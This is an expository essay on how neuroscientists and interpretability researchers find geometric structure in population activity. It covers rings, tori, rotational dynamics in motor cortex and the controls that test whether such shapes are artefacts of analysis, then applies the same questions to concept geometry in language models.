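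m = Wr

where W is a table of weights. Any change in r that W turns into zero leaves the muscles as they were. For example, if a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' rates, one neuron can speed up by five spikes per second while the other slows down by five, and the muscle does nothing. The directions along which such changes occur make up the null space of W.

*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes an experiment in which Kaufman and colleagues recorded from dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex in monkeys that saw a target, waited for a signal, and then reached along a straight or curved path. According to The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior*, activity moved in one direction during planning and spread into an orthogonal set of dimensions when the arm moved.

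Later work supports part of this account. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* found the same sequence whether monkeys reached on a cue, at a moment of their own choosing, or almost automatically. In the automatic reaches, planning activity came only a few tens of milliseconds before movement activity, so an enforced wait can't be producing the planning activity. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* considered whether inhibitory cells might act as a gate instead. Its recordings revealed no cells that did this, though the electrodes could have missed a rare class.

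The null-space account may not extend to other movements. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, recorded from the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the eye movement that followed, which they count as evidence against the account. They suggest that this area sets how strongly visual motion drives the eyes, so its activity can rise without moving them. Lebedev adds that the account also appears to contradict some earlier results on arm movements.

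*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reserves "manifold" for a reproducible geometry or topology and uses "subspace" for a set of axes that a projection method picks out. By that standard, Kaufman and colleagues found subspaces, since their finding is about straight directions. They defined these subspaces by their effect on the muscles, so a direction that has no effect on the muscles could still affect another target. The same algebra applies to a transformer, where a direction in the residual stream has no effect on a block if the block's input weights map it to zero.

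### The ring and the torus

The best evidence for curved manifolds comes from the brain's navigation system. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way. Since direction is an angle, the joint activity of many such cells should trace a ring as the head turns, and Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues reported such a ring in 2019. Recordings from a few dozen cells are enough to see it. The Transmitter describes the ring found in the thalamus of rodents as consistent across individuals and persistent during sleep.

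The sleep result is more informative than the waking one, because tuning curves already explain the ring in a waking animal. During sleep the head is still, so no change in head direction drives the population's activity. If the activity stays on the ring anyway, something inside the brain must keep it there. The leading proposal is a continuous attractor network, in which connections between the cells restrict activity to a continuous family of patterns, whatever the input.

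Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, provide a harder test. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. Cells in the same group, or module, have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are offset from one another. When the animal walks one step along the lattice, every cell in the module returns to the same point in its cycle, so the population's state repeats in two independent directions. The possible states therefore form a rhombus with its opposite edges glued together, which is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with an intrinsic dimension of two.

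Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape with silicon probes that record from hundreds of cells at once. They recorded 7,671 units in three rats and identified six modules. Their main analysis used only cells that responded to position and not to head direction, between 65 and 149 per module when the rats foraged in an open arena. They reduced the activity to six principal axes and then applied persistent cohomology, a method that places a ball around each recorded state and lets the balls grow. As the balls merge, holes appear in the combined shape and later fill in. The holes that last longest reflect the shape of the data, while short-lived ones mostly reflect noise and sampling. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had exactly these features, and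 each lasted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

Single cells were also easier to describe on the torus. A grid cell with many firing fields in the room usually had just one field on the torus. In five of the six modules, position on the torus carried more information per spike than position in the arena. When the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track with spokes, the lattice became distorted, but the cells' fields stayed in similar places on the torus. They shifted by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees when Gardner and colleagues shuffled the cells.

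The torus was detectable in five of six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four of six during slow-wave sleep. The cells' firing maps on the torus correlated with their waking maps at about 0.8, compared with 0.01 for shuffled cells. One module without a detectable torus had only 72 cells in the sleep recordings, perhaps too few. Another showed no torus in slow-wave sleep when the analysis included all 111 cells, but showed one when it included only the 69 that fired in bursts, so this result about the population depended on sorting the individual cells by type.

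Whether the torus is evidence for an attractor depends on the sleep data. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* points out that the symmetry of grid maps already leads one to expect a torus, and inputs from other areas could produce one without an attractor. But the correlations among place cells in the hippocampus change between environments and between waking and sleep. Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict a torus that survives those changes, although they do not rule out a contribution from feedforward inputs. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* strengthens their case by finding the torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, where the behaviour had only one dimension.

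Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed real data and a simple model in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* and found that rhythmic firing plays a key role in whether the torus appears. The shape may therefore depend on the timing of spikes as well as on where each cell fires. These recordings also do not establish that any other brain area reads position on the torus.

Curved structure also appears outside navigation. Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, found a circular manifold for the angle of a rotated stimulus. The ring might simply reflect the stimulus, since the angles of the images themselves formed a circle. The Transmitter describes a case in which the amount of curvature seems to matter. Hansem Sohn and colleagues trained monkeys to estimate time intervals and recorded from the dorsal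 medial frontal cortex. When the interval was more uncertain, the manifold was more curved, which biased the activity towards the average interval.

### Similar structure in different animals

No two mammals have matching sets of neurons, so any code they share would have to exist at some level above the single cell. This is one of the main arguments for manifolds in The Transmitter's essay. The essayist's laboratory and colleagues found that population activity had a very similar structure in individuals performing similar behaviours. The rings and tori also recur from animal to animal. In the worm *C. elegans*, other researchers recorded from genetically identified cells that every individual has, and found nearly identical geometry for locomotion across individuals. According to the essay, the activity of individual cells showed "only echoes" of this structure.

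Some of the similarity may have a cause outside the brain. Two animals that make the same movements with similar bodies must produce similar muscle commands, and two that explore the same room receive similar input. Any population of neurons that encodes these variables would share some of their structure. This explanation doesn't account for the grid-cell results during sleep, when behaviour and input are largely absent, but it could account for some of the similarity between behaving animals. The worm result also supports the neuron view in one respect, because it relies on cells that researchers can match one to one.

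### How many dimensions the visual cortex uses

Describing activity in visual cortex takes many more coordinates than describing a ring or a torus. Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons simultaneously in mice looking at nearly 3,000 natural images. They showed each image twice and counted only the variance that the two showings shared, to separate the responses from noise. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that the variance along the nth principal axis was proportional to 1/n. The Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019) describes the activity as neither low-dimensional nor completely uncorrelated.

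Under this rule, there is no natural cutoff for the number of axes. With 10,000 neurons, about 75 axes account for half the variance and about 900 account for three quarters. Each time the number of axes doubles, they account for roughly 7 per cent more of the total variance.

Stringer and colleagues explained the rule as a compromise between carrying information and keeping the code smooth. A population carries the most information if its variance is spread evenly over many axes. But they proved that if the variance falls off more slowly than 1/n, the code can't be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. On this account, the mouse's visual cortex is about as high-dimensional as a smooth code allows.

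A reanalysis has weakened that conclusion. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed in simulations that the original method gives biased estimates when noise is strong. They developed another estimator and applied it to the seven original recordings. The variance fell slowly over the first ten axes, roughly as 1/n^0.5, and then more steeply, as 1/n^1.2. On average, 357 axes captured three quarters of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n rule.

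However, another common measure moved the other way. The participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ's are the variances along the principal axes. It equals 1 if one axis has all the variance, and N if N axes share it equally. Pospisil and Pillow found it to be 1.68 times as high as the 1/n rule implies, because the first ten axes are closer to equal than that rule allows. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had found. That is right for the count of axes, but a reader who saw only the participation ratio would conclude the opposite.

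The leading axes were in some ways better units of description than single neurons. The first ten had a signal-to-noise ratio at least 4.9 times that of the average neuron, and according to the published version, models of visual cortex predict the leading axes more than 25 per cent better than they predict single cells. But the neurons were not interchangeable. In three recordings with labelled inhibitory cells, those cells tended to respond to a leading axis with the same sign, while other cells were more evenly divided between positive and negative responses. The distances between states alone would not reveal this pattern.

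Researchers have measured the same fall-off elsewhere. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in a monkey's primary visual cortex, using only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law in human brain scans over nearly four orders of magnitude, with dimensions that different people share. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured it in mice in complete darkness.

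| Recording | Number of cells | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images, original analysis | About 10,000 | About 1 |
| The same recordings, reanalysed by Pospisil and Pillow | About 10,000 | About 0.5 for the first ten axes, then 1.2 |
| Macaque visual cortex, natural images | 166 | About 1 |
| Mouse cortex, darkness (Pachitariu and colleagues) | 2,385 to 10,344 | 0.7 to 0.85 |
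| Mouse hippocampus, area CA1, darkness (Pachitariu and colleagues) | 2,961 to 8,566 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how many axes are needed to capture a given share of the variance. Pachitariu and colleagues calculate that in a population of 10,000 neurons, capturing half the variance takes about 1,500 axes if the exponent is 2/3, but only three if it is 4/3. They found that a simulated network with random symmetric connections has an exponent of about 2/3, close to the value they measured in cortex. A high linear dimension can therefore arise from generic wiring and does not necessarily mean that the population encodes hundreds of separate variables.

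Larger recordings have raised the question of whether the number of dimensions ever levels off. Vaziri and Manley (2024), in *Revealing the geometry of neuronal population dynamics and scaling of neuronal dimensionality*, presented work that follows individual cells across the cortex. Their group reported that the dimension keeps growing with the number of cells, in samples of up to a million neurons. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* finds that it grows more slowly than the number of neurons. These findings can both be true. Under the 1/n rule, a hundredfold increase in neurons, from 10,000 to a million, would raise the participation ratio only from about 58 to about 126, and the number of axes needed for three quarters of the variance from about 900 to about 27,000.

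For a single angle and bell-shaped tuning curves, De and Chaudhuri's theory implies that the variance along successive axes falls off exponentially. But *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a 2026 poster from University College London, reports that the variance of responses in mouse visual cortex to finely spaced stripe patterns follows a power law. The real tuning curves must therefore be less smooth than bell-shaped ones. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, which analysed between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, found no limit to the information a growing population carries about a small difference in angle.

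These measurements are evidence against the idea that cortical activity generally stays near a flat space of a few dimensions. The activity could still lie on a manifold, since a curved surface can spread over many axes and natural images vary in many ways. A language model reading ordinary text is more like a mouse viewing photographs than a monkey reaching for one of eight buttons, so finding a circle for the months is not a good reason to expect the rest of the model's activity to be equally simple.

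### One decision variable in premotor cortex

Decisions are harder to study than edges or head directions because the variable is internal and takes a different course on every trial. In premotor cortex, some neurons ramp steadily up or down as a monkey decides, but most have more complicated responses. Many neuroscientists inferred from this variety that the underlying dynamics were complex too. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Mikhail Genkin, Krishna Shenoy, Chandramouli Chandrasekaran and Tatiana Engel tested the simpler explanation that all the neurons follow one decision variable, but each has its own tuning curve for it.

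Two monkeys, T and O, looked at a checkerboard of 225 red and green squares and touched a red or green target to report which colour was more common. They could answer whenever they were ready. Electrodes with 16 contacts recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex.

The model has a single variable x that changes during the trial according to

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here x tends to move downhill in the potential Φ, ξ(t) is random noise, and D sets the strength of that noise. Each trial starts from a value of x drawn from a distribution and ends when x reaches one of two boundaries, which represent the left and right choices. Neuron i fires at a rate fᵢ(x), with the usual random variation in its spikes. fᵢ is the neuron's tuning curve, except that x is now an internal quantity that nobody can observe directly.

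Genkin and colleagues inferred the potential, the starting distribution and the tuning curves together from the spikes, without giving the model the monkey's choices. They let each function take any shape, so the model could fit noise. To reduce this risk, they fitted it separately to two halves of the trials and kept only features that appeared in both.

They first fitted each neuron separately, succeeding for 117 of 128 units from monkey T and 67 of 88 from monkey O. The neurons' average responses looked very different, but their potentials looked similar, with mean correlations of 0.86 and 0.88. The potentials sloped down almost steadily towards the correct choice and had a single barrier in front of the wrong one. Easier checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier, consistent with faster and more accurate decisions. The tuning curves hardly changed with the stimulus.

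These fits explained a median of 28 per cent of the variation in spike times for monkey T and 20 per cent for monkey O. Some variation will always be left over, because no model of firing rates can predict the exact time of each spike. The unexplained variation correlated at 0.80 and 0.73 with an independent estimate of this randomness, so the model seems to have explained most of the variation it could.

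Similar potentials do not prove that neurons share a variable, because two neurons could have the same potential while their variables move towards opposite choices on the same trial. Genkin and colleagues therefore fitted each group of simultaneously recorded neurons with a single shared x. The fit succeeded in 11 of 15 sessions for monkey T and 13 of 15 for monkey O.

| Test | Monkey T | Monkey O |
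|---|---|---|
| Spike-time variation explained, separate x for each neuron | 27% | 19% |
| Spike-time variation explained, one shared x | 25% | 15% |
| Choices predicted from one neuron | 68.7% | 59.2% |
| Choices predicted from the group | 89.9% | 73.2% |

The shared variable explained spikes only slightly less accurately and predicted choices much more accurately, where chance is 50 per cent. It also predicted choices better than a standard decoder that Genkin and colleagues trained directly on the choices. In the most demanding test, they estimated x from all the neurons but one and used it to predict the remaining neuron's spikes. This worked better than using that neuron's own average response for monkey T, but for monkey O the advantage was small and not statistically significant.

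The result combines the two views of neural coding. A neuron's average response over time looks irregular, but plotting its firing against x gives a tuning curve in the same sense as Hubel and Wiesel's. Finding x requires a population, because a single neuron gives only a poor estimate of it. Together the tuning curves trace out a curved path with an intrinsic dimension of one. Its linear dimension is higher, with the first three principal axes holding 56.0, 26.8 and 5.2 per cent of the variance. Replacing the tuning curves with straight lines made the fit significantly worse.

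The curvature also explains why the direction that encodes the choice appears to rotate during a trial in linear analyses. If the state moves along a curve, a line fitted early in the trial will point in a different direction from one fitted later.

Genkin and colleagues also compared the recordings with a classic simulated circuit, in which two pools of excitatory neurons compete through shared inhibition. The potential inferred from its spikes had a single barrier, as in the recordings. But neurons within each pool had identical tuning, so the path spanned only two linear dimensions. A second network with more widely distributed connections had the same dynamics but much more varied tuning, like that of the real neurons. The rules that govern x therefore do not determine the shape of the manifold.

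The evidence has clear limits. Genkin and colleagues chose the 128 and 88 units from pools of 546 and 450 for high firing rates, enough trials and above-median selectivity for the choice. This excluded most cells with weak or no choice signals, which could track something else. They analyzed only the four hardest levels of the task, because the method needs some wrong answers, and they counted as few as three suitable units in a session as a population. Their main comparison, between one shared variable and a separate one for each neuron, tests whether the neurons share x but not whether a second coordinate would improve the fit.

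The recorded neurons responded to the side the monkey chose and not to the colour, so the variable x may be closer to a plan to reach left or right than to a judgement about the checkerboard. Areas that weigh the colours could encode the decision differently. The task also had only two possible answers, and a choice among many would probably need more than one coordinate. Nothing in these recordings suggests that a single variable could explain the responses of visual cortex to natural images.

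## Simulated controls: is population structure a by-product?

Researchers found every ring, torus and plane in the recordings by applying several analysis steps, usually averaging, smoothing and PCA followed by a more specialised method. These steps can make ordinary data look orderly. To test for this, researchers simulate data that lack the structure, run the same analysis on them, and check whether the structure appears anyway. A long dispute over one motor cortex finding shows how hard it is to choose a fair simulation.

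### Rotation during reaching

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, contrasted two accounts of motor cortex. On the tuning account, the firing rate of neuron n at time t is a function of the movement at that time:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(hand velocity, target position, …)

The cosine rule from 1986 is an example. On the dynamical account, the population's present state determines how it changes next:

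dr/dt = f(r) + u

where r is the list of all firing rates and u is input from elsewhere. The population then generates the movement, and any tuning of single cells to direction or speed is incidental.

Churchland and colleagues doubted the tuning account because single cells in motor cortex behave irregularly. A cell's firing rate may rise and fall several times during one reach, and its preferred direction often reverses. Its preferences while the monkey plans a reach are almost uncorrelated with its preferences during the reach itself.

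They analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, plus 364 recordings from implanted arrays in two of them. The monkeys made between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, depending on the data set. Churchland and colleagues averaged each neuron's response to each kind of reach, reduced the population to six principal components, and fitted 200 milliseconds of movement activity with the equation

dX/dt = MX

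Here X is the state, described by six numbers, and M is a six-by-six matrix. They required M to be skew-symmetric, which means that exchanging its rows and columns reverses every sign. In two dimensions, this leaves only one free number, ω:

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂  and  dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The state's velocity is then always at right angles to its position, since x₁(−ωx₂) + x₂(ωx₁) = 0. Its distance from the origin stays fixed, so it circles at ω radians per second. In six dimensions there can be three such planes, each with its own speed. The method, called jPCA, picks out the plane with the strongest rotation.

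In the recordings, the state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even reaches in opposite directions. Planning activity set where the rotation started. The best plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, and the skew-symmetric matrix fitted nearly as well as the best unrestricted one. When the monkeys reached faster, the rotation became larger but not faster.

Reaching is not rhythmic, so it was unclear how a rotation could contribute to it. Churchland and colleagues showed that the sum of two rotations with fixed frequencies (2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set) could fit the recorded activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

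The case against tuning rested on simulations. Churchland and colleagues simulated populations of neurons tuned to the velocity and speed of the recorded reaches, matching the real data in number of neurons, firing rates and noise. They simulated others tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither kind of population produced consistent rotations, and neither did the recorded muscle activity.

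### Tuned neurons with different delays

The simulated neurons were unrealistic in that their activity all had the same delay relative to the hand. In earlier recordings, the delay varied from cell to cell with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, gave delays of this kind to 200 simulated cosine-tuned neurons in a task with 13 reach directions. This time jPCA revealed clear rotation.

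They scored the rotation by dividing the fit of the best skew-symmetric matrix by that of the best unrestricted matrix, so a score of 1 means pure rotation. The tuned neurons with delays scored 0.79, and a simulated dynamical system built from Churchland's two rotations scored 0.97. Both gave convincing plots, so a plot could not show which account was correct.

Michaels and colleagues therefore designed a permutation test. For each neuron separately, they scrambled which response belonged to which reach, so that a neuron's response to a leftward reach might replace its response to an upward one. Every neuron kept its own responses and delay. Scrambling also changes the correlations between neurons, on which PCA depends, so they used only scrambled data sets whose covariance matrix was at least 95 per cent similar to the original.

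The rotation should persist after scrambling if it comes from the delays, but weaken if it comes from a rule that links all the neurons on each reach.

| Simulated population | Rotation score | Result of the scrambling test |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to velocity, with varied delays | 0.79 | p = 0.71 |
| Tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, with varied delays | 0.89 | p = 0.09 |
| Dynamical system with two rotations | 0.97 | p < 0.001 |

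A low p-value means that few scrambled data sets rotated as strongly as the original. The motor cortex recordings also rotated significantly by this test, and Michaels and colleagues concluded that a dynamical system explains them better than tuning does. But the richer tuning model's p-value was 0.09, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05, so an even more elaborate tuning model might pass the test.

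They also trained a recurrent network of 200 units to produce the hand's velocity. Its state rotated, but many of its units also looked tuned. A population vector could decode the reach from them even though their preferred directions were unstable. Tuned cells and successful decoding are therefore expected on either account, so the 1986 result cannot distinguish between the two.

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, from the same year, uses a test that does not depend on finding rotations. It treats recordings as a three-dimensional array of neurons, conditions and times. If each neuron responds to a weighted sum of a few outside signals, the array is simplest along the neuron dimension, meaning that a few patterns across neurons are enough to reconstruct it. If instead the population's state follows a linear rule, each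 condition's whole course depends on its starting state, and the array is simplest along the condition dimension. All the data sets from visual cortex were simplest along the neuron dimension, and all those from motor cortex along the condition dimension. Among existing models of motor cortex, only dynamical ones matched the motor cortex result.

### Sequences and travelling waves

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, sorted the 218 neurons in one of Churchland's data sets by when their average activity peaked. A wave of activity ran through the population in roughly the same order across the 108 kinds of reach.

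A population's state can rotate just because its neurons fire in a consistent order. If two neurons' rates follow sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, plotting one against the other gives a circle. Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 untuned neurons, each producing a bell-shaped burst of random size one millisecond after the previous neuron. jPCA produced circles as long as the sequence started earlier in some conditions than in others. The circles disappeared when all the neurons fired at once. The researchers also used linear regression to make the real recordings trace arbitrary figures.

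They objected to Michaels and colleagues' permutation test for a related reason. By default, jPCA first subtracts each neuron's average response across conditions. If scrambling leaves the population's response nearly the same in every condition, mostly noise remains after the subtraction, and jPCA finds no circles even though the sequence is intact. When they scrambled the real data, jPCA returned noise. When they then delayed the responses by 100 milliseconds in half of the conditions, jPCA found circles again.

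This makes jPCA plots poor evidence on their own, but it explains the original finding less well, because that finding concerned differences between reaches. The 100-millisecond delay put a shared difference between conditions back into the data, and the circles depended on that difference. In the recordings, each reach started at its own point on the rotation, which a single sequence common to all reaches doesn't explain.

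Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found that a travelling wave is sufficient for the state to rotate within one condition. Whether rotations line up across conditions depends mostly on how much activity varies between conditions compared with within them. They still regard rotations and travelling waves as typically the same phenomenon.

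The reason that waves and rotations go together is mathematical. If neurons fire in sequence, the covariance between two of them depends mainly on how far apart they are in the order. The covariance matrix then has the same value all along each diagonal, much like the circulant matrix for evenly spaced tuning curves, and its principal axes are again approximately sine waves. For example, three neurons might fire one after another, with a variance of 1 each, a covariance of 0.5 between neighbours and none between the first and third. The principal axes are then:

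| Axis | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.50 |

The weights on successive axes trace half a wave, a full wave, and one and a half waves. As activity passes from neuron 1 to neuron 3, the state on the first two axes moves in an arc from (0.50, 0.71) through (0.71, 0) to (0.50, −0.71), even though the example includes nothing about movement or computation.

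The same reasoning applies to time. Neighbouring moments in a smooth signal have similar values, so the covariance between two moments depends largely on the gap between them. Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA can produce oscillations from smooth data that contain none. Michaels and colleagues had already seen this problem in their simulated neurons, whose higher principal components resembled a series of waves not present in any individual neuron. Such components form a curve often called a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

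Projection can distort a path as well. Kuzmina and colleagues measured how sharply the population's paths bend in the full space of 218 neurons and again after PCA. After projection, some paths bent in a different direction, and others had sharp turns that were absent in the full space.

### Surrogate data

A control built on one simulated model rules out only that model. Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a more general control in 2017. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied this control to recordings from people with paralysis. The paper explains the concern behind it, which is that almost any pattern may turn up by chance in a data set with many neurons and complicated responses.

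The researcher starts with the block of neurons, times and conditions, and measures the averages and correlations along each side separately. The correlations across neurons show which cells vary together, those across times show how smooth the activity is, and those across conditions show which conditions produce similar activity. The researcher then generates many random data sets, called surrogates, that match these measurements but have no other structure. The same analysis, such as a fit with a skew-symmetric matrix, is run on the real data and on each surrogate. If the real data fit clearly better than nearly all the surrogates, smoothness and correlation alone do not explain the rotation.

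Surrogates lose any coordination that links one side of the block to another. For example, neuron 2 might follow neuron 1 by a quarter of a cycle on every reach. Neither set of correlations captures this rule, because it connects particular neurons to particular times. According to the survey by Kuzmina and colleagues, this kind of control confirmed that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features.

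The result rules out the most deflationary explanation, that any smooth and correlated activity would look like this. It probably doesn't rule out a travelling wave, because a wave's fixed order of firing also links each neuron to particular times, and the surrogates would lose that order too.

Even a rotation that passes these controls may not originate in motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotation in area 2 of the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, and in the movements of the arm. In area 2, the skew-symmetric fit explained 51 per cent of the change in state, compared with 66 per cent for an unrestricted matrix. For the arm, the figures were 39 and 51 per cent. The rotation could therefore arise from a feedback loop that includes the arm. Churchland and colleagues had left open which circuit produces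 the rotation, but they noted that feedback from the limb can't explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds, when the hand has not yet moved.

Rotation isn't a general feature of motor cortex activity either. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* found rotation during reaching but little or none during grasping, although single neurons had equally varied responses in both.

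Rotation during reaching is a real regularity that smoothness and simple velocity tuning do not explain. The remaining dispute is whether rotation is the mechanism that produces the movement or one way of describing an ordered sequence of firing.

### A strong and a weak principle

Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, describes two attitudes researchers take to such results. Under the weak principle, PCA and similar methods are convenient summaries of complicated data. Under the strong principle, they reveal the signal that the circuit computes with, which is spread across many neurons because single neurons are noisy and fragile. Taken to its extreme, the strong principle implies that a cell that fires before a left turn only contributes a lot to the path through state space that produces the turn, and is not itself tuned to left turns.

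Humphries shows that the same recording can support either principle. In one case, researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of spontaneously moving mice, and 128 dimensions accounted for about 86 per cent of the variance. The researchers considered this high-dimensional, but 128 is only about 1.3 per cent of the number of neurons. The count may be too low, because the microscope took only two frames per second, which made neurons that fired at different moments within half a second look synchronised. It may also be too high as a count of intrinsic dimensions, because the method was linear.

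The time step alone can greatly change the estimated number of dimensions. Humphries applied PCA to a recording of 95 neurons from a sea slug's motor system and found fewer dimensions as he divided the recording into longer steps. Researchers rarely know how quickly downstream cells read the activity, so they seldom have a principled way to choose the step length.

He also argues that mixed selectivity, a popular piece of evidence, supports neither principle. A low-dimensional signal would make single neurons look as if they had mixed selectivity, but mixed selectivity also occurs in high-dimensional codes.

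Two of the tests Humphries proposes use comparisons instead of a fixed threshold. One counts only the dimensions that exceed those of a null model with no low-dimensional structure. The other adds neurons and checks whether the number of dimensions levels off, as the strong principle predicts. By the second test, the recordings of up to a million neurons favour the weak principle, because the dimension kept growing. But narrow tuning can spread a single angle over many linear dimensions, so growth over a limited range of sample sizes is not decisive. Humphries suspects that both principles apply in the brain.

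### Geometry that appears in random weights

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they find a regular arrangement of concepts in a language model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* proposes that models represent a concept such as "animal" as a vector and a set of categories as a polytope (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a similar shape in more dimensions). It also proposes that hierarchy appears as right angles, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Measurements in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models agreed with these predictions.

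In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the measurements where the pattern should not appear. They found the vectors for joy and sadness at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also found right angles and polytopes for five nonsense categories, each made of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. When they replaced the model's output vectors, which it uses to score each possible next token, with random ones, the animal categories still formed polytopes.

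The right angles come partly from whitening, which rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions. This pushes the vectors for different tokens towards right angles with one another. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, the angles can be exact, and the predicted hierarchy then holds for any choice of categories.

An example makes this easy to check. Let the words "soup", "Tuesday" and "gravel" have vectors s, t and g, each of length 1 and all at right angles. Define a meaningless category containing all three, with the average as its vector:

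v = (s + t + g)/3

The inner product of v with itself is 1/3, and so is its inner product with s. Therefore

v · (s − v) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the step from the category to one of its members is at right angles to the category. A subcategory containing only "soup" and "Tuesday" gives the same result.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. But the cosine between random directions in n dimensions is typically only about 1/√n away from zero. Gemma-2B, which Golechha and colleagues examined, has 2,048 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine of 0.02, or an angle within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Polytopes are also unsurprising, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a modest number of others, so nearly every set of categories will look like a set of corners.

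These controls show that right angles and polytopes, measured in this way, are not evidence that language models have hierarchies of concepts, though the models may still have them. Treating these shapes as evidence is similar to the mistake people can make with rotating plots, since in both cases part of the pattern comes from a transformation applied to the data beforehand.

### Circles that come from word statistics

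Random weights are a weak baseline for a circle of months, because random vectors would not put the months in calendar order. The word statistics of the text are a better baseline. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle from how often words appear near each other.

They began with word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences and nothing else. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The quantity that matters is approximately

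log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict. The embedding vectors are built from the principal axes of the matrix of these values for all pairs of words.

The value for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. The part of the matrix for months is therefore circulant, as it was for neurons with evenly spaced tuning curves. Its largest principal axes are a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, which place the months on a circle. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve, with smaller ripples from the higher-frequency waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activity of language models.

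When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months (excluding May, which has other meanings) in a circle in the right order. The months' co-occurrences with seasonal words still contain this information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In neuroscience terms, the time of year is a latent variable that many words jointly track.

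Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar result with a small network that only compresses text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages, then trained the network to compress each record into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct the record from them. The months formed a circle in the network's weights. PCA on the raw records, without the network, also arranged the months in a circle.

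Their explanation modifies the usual account of superposition, in which overlap between features is an error to minimise. Overlap can help when two words often appear together. For example, when "December" is present, it adds to the signal for "Christmas", which is likely to be present as well. The benefit depends on how much the network compresses the features. In a test with 12 artificial features that had circular correlations, a network with fewer than six dimensions placed them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own axis. The feature statistics were the same throughout, so predicting the shape also requires some knowledge of the network.

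*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. The extended theory predicts how the vectors for major and minor chords in Bach's chorales are arranged, with an average cosine of 0.98 between predicted and learned vectors. It also predicts a pattern based on a sphere for stars and other celestial objects, which appeared in five of the seven language models examined. Word statistics from four astronomy books were enough to recover a rough version of the sphere.

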